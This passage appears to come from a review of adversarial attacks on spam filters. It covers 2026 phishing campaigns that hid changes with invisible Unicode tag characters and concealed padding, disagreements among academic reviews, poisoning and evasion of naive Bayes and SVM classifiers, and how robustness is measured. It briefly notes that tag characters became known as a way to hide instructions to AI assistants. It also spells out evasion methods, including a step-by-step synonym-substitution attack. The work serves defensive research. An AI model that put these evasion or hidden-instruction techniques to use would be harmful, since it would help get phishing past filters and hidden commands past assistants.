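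He also gave an example of evasion. Gmail displayed only the last copy of an attachment repeated in an email, so a spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of many reputable websites. This was a good-word attack with domain names as the good words. At the time, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and other methods, so the spammer would have had to get past all of them at once.

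### Invisible characters in 2026

Spammers have since found better ways to hide their changes. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a largely obsolete block of "tag" characters that copy the ordinary keyboard characters but aren't displayed by most programs. Security researchers made the block well known in 2025 as a way to hide instructions to AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for such instructions in email and instead found phishing emails about business loans, whose sender had put one invisible character inside words such as "funding".

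The detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, fell roughly 80% by late March, and dropped sharply after 15 May. Around 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names. Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which gave it a respectable sending address.

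Inserting invisible characters into words is a form of obfuscation that, unlike the older kind, leaves the message looking normal to the recipient. If the sender splits "cheap" and "mortgage" this way, the four-word filter finds neither word, just as with "ch3ap m0rtgage". A filter that breaks the text at the invisible character may split "funding" into "fun" and "ding", and "fun" could even count as a good word. In Salman and colleagues' experiments on text messages, invisible characters hid most of the spam from a support vector machine.

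Text normalisation undoes the trick if it deletes the characters, but replacing them with spaces would leave "fun ding". The characters can also help identify spam, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains them. Microsoft's detector at first caught harmless messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters, but these were easy to exclude. Spammers can also use more common characters. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already recorded a steady rise in soft hyphens and word joiners, which are usually invisible too.

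Microsoft reports that checks that didn't rely on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These included sender and link reputation, machine-learning classifiers and tests of the sender's identity, but Microsoft doesn't say how many messages each caught. If the rate was the same on the busiest day, up to about 23,700 messages got past those checks, and Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox. It is also unclear why the sender stopped using the tag characters in May. The wider campaign had begun without them before February and continued afterwards.

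### Hidden good words in 2026

The other campaign used padding. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. The emails also contained hidden stories and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training", "notes" and "rhythm", to dilute the effect of "rewards", "expires" and "card". The senders combined several hiding methods, including text with no height and text placed thousands of pixels off the screen, so that the padding would stay hidden if one failed.

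These are good-word attacks much like the white-on-white text of 2003. Hiding the words removes the main drawback of padding, since a spammer can add 400 of them without distracting the reader from the sales pitch. A spammer can also choose words like "puppy" and "rhythm" without knowing the recipient, so they are better suited to attacking filters trained on everyone's mail than the personal filters Graham had in mind. Barracuda says that generative AI makes such filler easy to produce and different in every message, which would make it harder to block by looking for repeated text. Barracuda gives no figures for how much of the filler AI wrote.

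Some of the emails combined padding with obfuscation by inserting random zero-size text into a phrase, so that the reader saw "Your password expired" but the source code had random text in the middle of it. *Too salty to handle*, by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, describes both styles as widespread, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Talos found invisible characters between the letters of brand names, and French words hidden in an English phishing email to confuse the filter's language detection.

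A filter can undo both the padding and the splitting by reading only the text that the recipient would see. This is harder than deleting characters because legitimate mail also contains hidden content. Marketing emails contain invisible tracking images, and many emails include separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which appears. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but it counted emails that customers had reclassified, and these are unlikely to be typical of all mail.

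### The missing failure rates

Each of these companies chose what to publish, and most of them sell the protection they recommend. *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google's short account of its own filtering, treats users rarely feeling the need to check their spam folders as a sign of high precision. But someone who never looks in the folder wouldn't know what was missing from the inbox. Checking a vendor's figures is also a lot of work. As Graham-Cumming noted, a claim of 99.999% accuracy means one error in 100,000 messages, so a tester would have to sort hundreds of thousands of messages by hand to see even a few errors.

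Counts of detected attacks also leave out the most successful attacks, those that evaded detection. Barracuda counted only the million emails it recognised, and Microsoft counted only messages with characters from a single Unicode block. Neither total would include messages that used a different invisible character or were padded with ordinary visible prose. A sudden rise can mean that spammers have adopted a new trick or that a company has started looking for it. The jump in February was real growth, since Microsoft's detector was already running, but Barracuda gives no earlier count for comparison.

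Even a full count of missed messages would be weak evidence about naive Bayes or support vector machines, because deployed filters combine the text with other evidence. Suppose the sender and link checks alone catch 99% of a padded campaign. The whole system then catches 99% if the text classifier misses every message and 100% if it catches every message, so "over 99% caught" is compatible with almost any text classifier. None of the 2026 reports names the type of text classifier involved. Spammers' continued use of padding is also weak evidence, because the extra characters cost almost nothing to send and spammers may not know whether they help.

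A company could measure the effect of invisible characters on its text classifier by running the same messages through it with and without them, with the other checks switched off. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had compared messages in this way in its own moderation system, and that the invisible characters did not change the verdicts. ActiveCampaign published no figures, and its system screens the messages customers send rather than those recipients get.

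## What published reviews conclude and how robustness is measured

Most of the evidence about naive Bayes and support vector machines under attack comes from published experiments, because vendors' reports can't separate the text classifier from the rest of a mail system. Many readers know those experiments only through reviews. The reviewers agree that attackers can defeat both kinds of classifier, but they use the same terms for different attacks, disagree about how much an attacker is likely to know, and sometimes repeat a result without the conditions under which it held.

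### Six reviews

Barreno and colleagues cover intrusion detection, worm detection and spam filtering, and use the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, published in 2008, as a detailed example. They also describe how Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a malicious-code detector whose learner is much like naive Bayes, by adding irrelevant features to the malicious examples in its training data. The detector then blocked harmless traffic that had the same features.

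*Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) reviews only spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of attacks on machine learning, treats linear text classifiers mainly as the field's starting point. Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from 2014, when researchers showed that slightly altered images fool deep neural networks, because others had published similar attacks on linear spam filters ten years earlier. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) concentrates on deep networks and mentions naive Bayes as an early example, although all three authors had worked on the mixture defence for naive Bayes.

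The two most recent of these reviews still cover the older classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) lists seven attacks on spam filters, five of which target naive Bayes or a support vector machine. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) has a separate section on support vector machines.

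| Review | Subject | How the reviewers sort attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Learning systems in computer security | Influence, security violation, specificity |
| Bhowmick and Hazarika | Email spam filters | The spammer's trick, such as obfuscation or image spam |
| Biggio and Roli | Security and image recognition | The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability |
| Miller and colleagues | Mainly deep networks | Poisoning, evasion, reverse engineering |
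| Rosenberg and colleagues | Computer security | Seven characteristics, including whether the attack produces a working file or message |
| Ramirez and colleagues | Poisoning | Method, and whether the target is a neural network |

### The same word for different attacks

Barreno and colleagues call every attack on a trained classifier exploratory, including disguised spam such as the padded mortgage message. Miller and colleagues use the term only for attempts to learn about the classifier or its training data, and they classify disguised messages as test-time evasion.

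"Targeted" is also used inconsistently. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attacker who cares about a particular message, while Miller and colleagues use it for one who wants a particular wrong label. Biggio and Roli give the two ideas separate names and warn about the confusion. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the second idea is meaningless for a spam filter, because with two classes there is only one wrong label.

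Reviewers also differ on how to classify the goal of poisoning that raises errors in general. Biggio and Roli count it as an attack on availability, while Ramirez and colleagues describe it as an attack on the model's integrity.

"Dictionary attack" is probably the most misleading term. Lowd and Meek used it for adding random dictionary words to spam, which made the spam easier to catch. Nelson and colleagues used it for emailing a whole dictionary to a filter that learns from the mail it receives, which made SpamBayes block legitimate messages. These findings don't contradict each other because they concern different attacks.

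### How much the attacker knows

Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, as computer security researchers usually do. Biggio and Roli likewise recommend testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because the result is an upper limit on the damage. They add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker who knows that a system filters spam can guess roughly what its training data look like and which changes to a message might matter.

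Rosenberg and colleagues, by contrast, label any attack that needs full knowledge as unrealistic in computer security, including a 2014 experiment in which Biggio and colleagues added the most effective good words to spam. This seems too harsh for a linear filter, because Lowd and Meek's attackers found strong good words using only test messages, although they needed more than 60,000 of them.

Miller and colleagues consider it plausible that an attacker knows the classifier, but less plausible that the attacker also knows about a separate detector running beside it. For example, a spammer may know which words to pad a message with to get it past the filter, without knowing that another program looks for long lists of unrelated words.

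### What the reviewers conclude about linear and kernel classifiers

None of the reviewers argues that linear classifiers are robust. Biggio and Roli write that these classifiers were well known to be vulnerable to evasion before 2010, and that researchers were already trying to fix this by making the weights more even. They report that a regularisation penalty matched to the kind of attack does significantly better than those early methods in both spam filtering and malware detection, though the evidence comes from their own group's studies. Barreno and colleagues warn more generally that changes which protect a classifier against the worst case usually make it less effective on average.

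Lowd and Meek tested logistic regression (as maximum entropy) but no support vector machine. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the 2014 experiment, a linear support vector machine and logistic regression were equally accurate on unaltered mail, but logistic regression held up better as the attacker added good words. Lowd and Meek's figures for maximum entropy may therefore understate how easily good words defeat a linear support vector machine.

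Kernel machines once looked much safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel as a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They suggested that the kernel's complicated transformation was hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli object that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published the same year needs no inversion, because the gradient shows which features to change. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used that attack and showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. The 0.025% figure therefore applies only to the earlier attack, though a kernel may still increase the number of changes an attacker needs.

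Biggio and Roli reason that poisoned training examples must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so a defender can treat them as outliers. This was too optimistic, because the clustered poisoned examples that Koh and colleagues designed the same year passed five outlier filters. Poisoned examples do have to differ from clean data, but a filter fitted to data that includes them may not detect the difference.

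### One result, retold

The findings of Lowd and Meek's good-word study have changed in later citations. The study itself found that adding random words to spam did not get it past the filters, but adding well-chosen words did, even when the attacker had no access to the filter. It also found that maximum entropy was easier to beat than naive Bayes once the attacker could send test messages.

In 2006 Graham-Cumming reported that random and common words had failed against naive Bayes, but that "hammy" words, which are more likely in legitimate mail than in spam, had worked, as had both attacks that use test messages. His article therefore doesn't support the claim that passive attacks fail in general. He overstated the defence when he wrote that retraining prevented all the attack types. Lowd and Meek had tried it only against word lists found with test messages, and they called those experiments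 preliminary.

*Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues) describes the value of random words in passive attacks as disputed. It reports that getting a message past the filter takes 50 to 1,000 added common words, depending on the study, or about 150 words that are common in English but rare in spam.

Ten years after Graham-Cumming's article, Bhowmick and Hazarika wrote that Lowd and Meek had found naive Bayes "extremely vulnerable" to both passive and active attacks. Lowd and Meek had used those words about current spam filters in general, citing the worst case, in which adding a few dozen words got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages, naive Bayes was the more robust of their two filters, because the attacker had to add 29 words to get past it and only 9 to get past maximum entropy.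 Bhowmick and Hazarika don't mention the maximum entropy filter or that adding random words failed. They also repeat Graham-Cumming's conclusion that Bayesian poisoning is real, but omit his qualification that it is "either impractical or defeatable".

Two years later, Biggio and Roli cited Lowd and Meek, along with Dalvi and colleagues, as showing that a few careful changes could trick linear classifiers without making the spam much harder to read. "A few" is a fair description if the attacker knows the weights or can query the filter, but the best passive attacks needed more than 100 words. None of the cited papers tested the altered messages on readers.

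Ramirez and colleagues report that a gradient attack on support vector machines raised the error to between 15% and 20% with a single planted image, and they take this as proof that these classifiers are highly vulnerable. They do not mention that the training set had 100 images, so the planted image made up 1% of the data. In a training set of 10,000, one image would make up 0.01%.

### A curve instead of a single number

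Biggio and Roli recommend reporting robustness as a *security evaluation curve*, which plots a classifier's performance against attack strength, such as the number of words a spammer may change or the number of poisoned examples. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend these curves for comparing defences.

Two spam filters can have the same average robustness but let through different amounts of spam under the same attack. Suppose every spam message needs five added words to get past filter A, while half of the messages need one word to get past filter B and the other half need nine. The average is five for both. A spammer who adds four words to each message gets none past A and half past B, while one who adds six gets all of them past A and still only half past B. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on how many words the spammer adds.

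Curves from real tests also cross. In Jorgensen and colleagues' experiment, the linear support vector machine caught slightly more spam than the split-term method on ordinary mail, but far less under the heaviest padding. Lowd and Meek report how many words are needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, which corresponds to one point on that filter's curve.

Biggio and Roli prefer attacks that seek the most confident misclassification within a fixed limit on changes to the text over attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, because the former show how far performance can fall at each limit. Attacks that stop just past the boundary show how many changes the attacker needs on average, which guarantees nothing about the worst case.

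Miller and colleagues dispute the common belief that stronger attacks succeed more often, because a stronger attack may also be easier to detect. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the horizontal axis of a plot of attack success shows the most an attacker may change or how much the attacker did change. The success of the best attack can't fall as the limit rises, since the attacker is free to change less, but success can fall as the actual amount of change rises. Karlberger and colleagues mention a program that detects blocks of added words, and a spammer who doesn't know about it could be caught by adding more.

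Miller and colleagues also point out that the strength of a poisoning attack depends on both the share of the training set that the attacker controls and how far each planted example departs from an ordinary one. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was small by the first measure, at 1% of the messages, but very large by the second, because each attack email was as long as about 300 ordinary ones.

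### Holding false alarms constant

Evasion results for two filters are comparable only if both have the same false positive rate, meaning they block the same share of legitimate mail. A filter that blocks every message can't be evaded, and Lowd and Meek's filters were more vulnerable at a false positive rate of 5% than at 10%.

Precision, the share of blocked mail that is spam, is a poor substitute because it depends on the ratio of spam to ham. For example, a filter that catches 90% of spam and blocks 1% of ham will block 900 spam and 10 ham from 1,000 messages of each kind, for a precision of 98.9%. With 9,000 ham messages instead, the same filter blocks 90 of them and its precision drops to 90.9%.

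Poisoning tests need a different rule because the attack can raise the false positive rate. If testers reset the threshold after a dictionary attack to restore the old rate, the filter misses more spam instead. Reporting both false positives and missed spam at the threshold the filter's owner would use avoids this problem.

### Attacks designed for the classifier under test

The PDF case shows why testers need to design an attack for each classifier. Rosenberg and colleagues use a separate category, the transparent-box attack, for attackers who know the defence as well as the model, because only they can plan an attack around the defence.

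The same researcher usually plays both the attacker and the defender, and Miller and colleagues warn that knowledge can leak from one role to the other. They want researchers to state what each side knows and to keep that knowledge separate during the experiment. Two of the defence tests described earlier break this rule. Globerson and Roweis let the defender know the strength of the attack, and Lowd and Meek tuned their retraining on the test data.

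### Edits to features and edits to text

Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish feature-vector attacks, which produce only a new list of numbers, from end-to-end attacks, which produce something the attacker could send. The difference is large for programs, where changing one instruction may stop the program from running. They consider it smaller for email, because changing a word doesn't break the message.

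A spammer can turn any list of extra words into a real email by pasting them at the end, although the reader may see them. Removing words is harder, since a feature vector with "cheap" and "mortgage" set to zero may not correspond to any message that sells a mortgage. Fractional word counts do not correspond to any message. Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless rate the prediction game of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer as end-to-end, although its simulated sender chooses new feature values and writes no emails.

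Karlberger and colleagues did rewrite emails. Their program replaced each suspicious word with a synonym that looked less like spam:

1. Train SpamAssassin's Bayesian test on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages, and look up the spam probability of every word in the message.
2. For each word above a chosen probability, such as 60%, find words with the same or a broader meaning in WordNet, a database that groups words by sense.
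3. Use a second program to work out which sense fits the sentence, so that "car" becomes "automobile" and not "cabin".
4. Substitute the candidate with the lowest spam probability.

In one version, if no better word existed and the original was very suspicious, the program replaced a letter with a look-alike, such as "@" for "a". The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's filter, but the attack depends on different filters treating the same words as signs of spam. To check that spam vocabulary is stable, Karlberger and colleagues compared the 100 most common tokens in each month's spam during 2006. In each of three archives, an average of about 80 of one month's top 100 tokens were also in the top 100 of any other month.

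They then tested 100 real spam messages. The table gives the number that each filter failed to recognise.

| Filter | Original words | Synonyms only | Synonyms and swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 53 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 | 23 |

Synonyms caused nearly all the damage. DSPAM, which relies most on its Bayesian test, was hurt the most. SpamAssassin's overall performance barely changed, partly because it also checks links against lists of known spam sites, but its Bayesian test became much less effective. The share of messages given that test's most spam-like score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share given its most innocent score rose from 10% to 25%.

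The experiment meets the demand for real text better than most, but it has other gaps. Every test message was spam and the filters ran at their standard settings, so the results include no false positive rate. The team also removed the headers and undid existing disguises by hand before the test, which may be why the filters missed so much of the original spam. When the program couldn't identify a single sense of a word, it chose among all of them, so some of those messages may have been hard for a buyer to understand.

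### A checklist for poisoning tests

Suya and colleagues criticised earlier poisoning tests on classifiers with convex losses, such as support vector machines. Some used very small datasets and no competing attacks, some planted examples that could not exist, and others tried too few datasets or models. The best-known poisoning studies of a Bayesian text filter and of a support vector machine can be checked for the same problems.

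| Question | Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Gradient attack on a support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| How much clean training data? | Up to 10,000 emails | 100 images |
| Compared with other attacks? | Three word lists, including a theoretical best | The label flip from which it starts |
| Could the poison exist? | Yes for the two real word lists, no for the ideal one | Yes, as an altered image |
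| How varied are the tests? | One email collection, one filter | One collection of handwritten digits |

The SpamBayes study is strong on size and validity but weak on variety, since a multinomial naive Bayes filter might react differently. The gradient attack study is weak on both size and variety. Biggio and Roli's own illustration of poisoning, which used a form of logistic regression and 200 training images of three digits, has the same limits.

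Suya and colleagues met their own standard by running four attacks on two kinds of linear classifier and several datasets, of which only Enron was text. They measured harm as the rise in error in percentage points, and counted an attack as effective if that rise exceeded the poisoning rate. They acknowledge that the ratio to the original error may matter more in security, but leave that question open. The choice of measure affects how the datasets compare. The error rose by 2.7 points for the digits 6 and 9, 7.9 for the photographs of dogs and fish, and 31.9 for the Enron emails, but in all three cases it ended up roughly ten to twelve times as high as the clean error.
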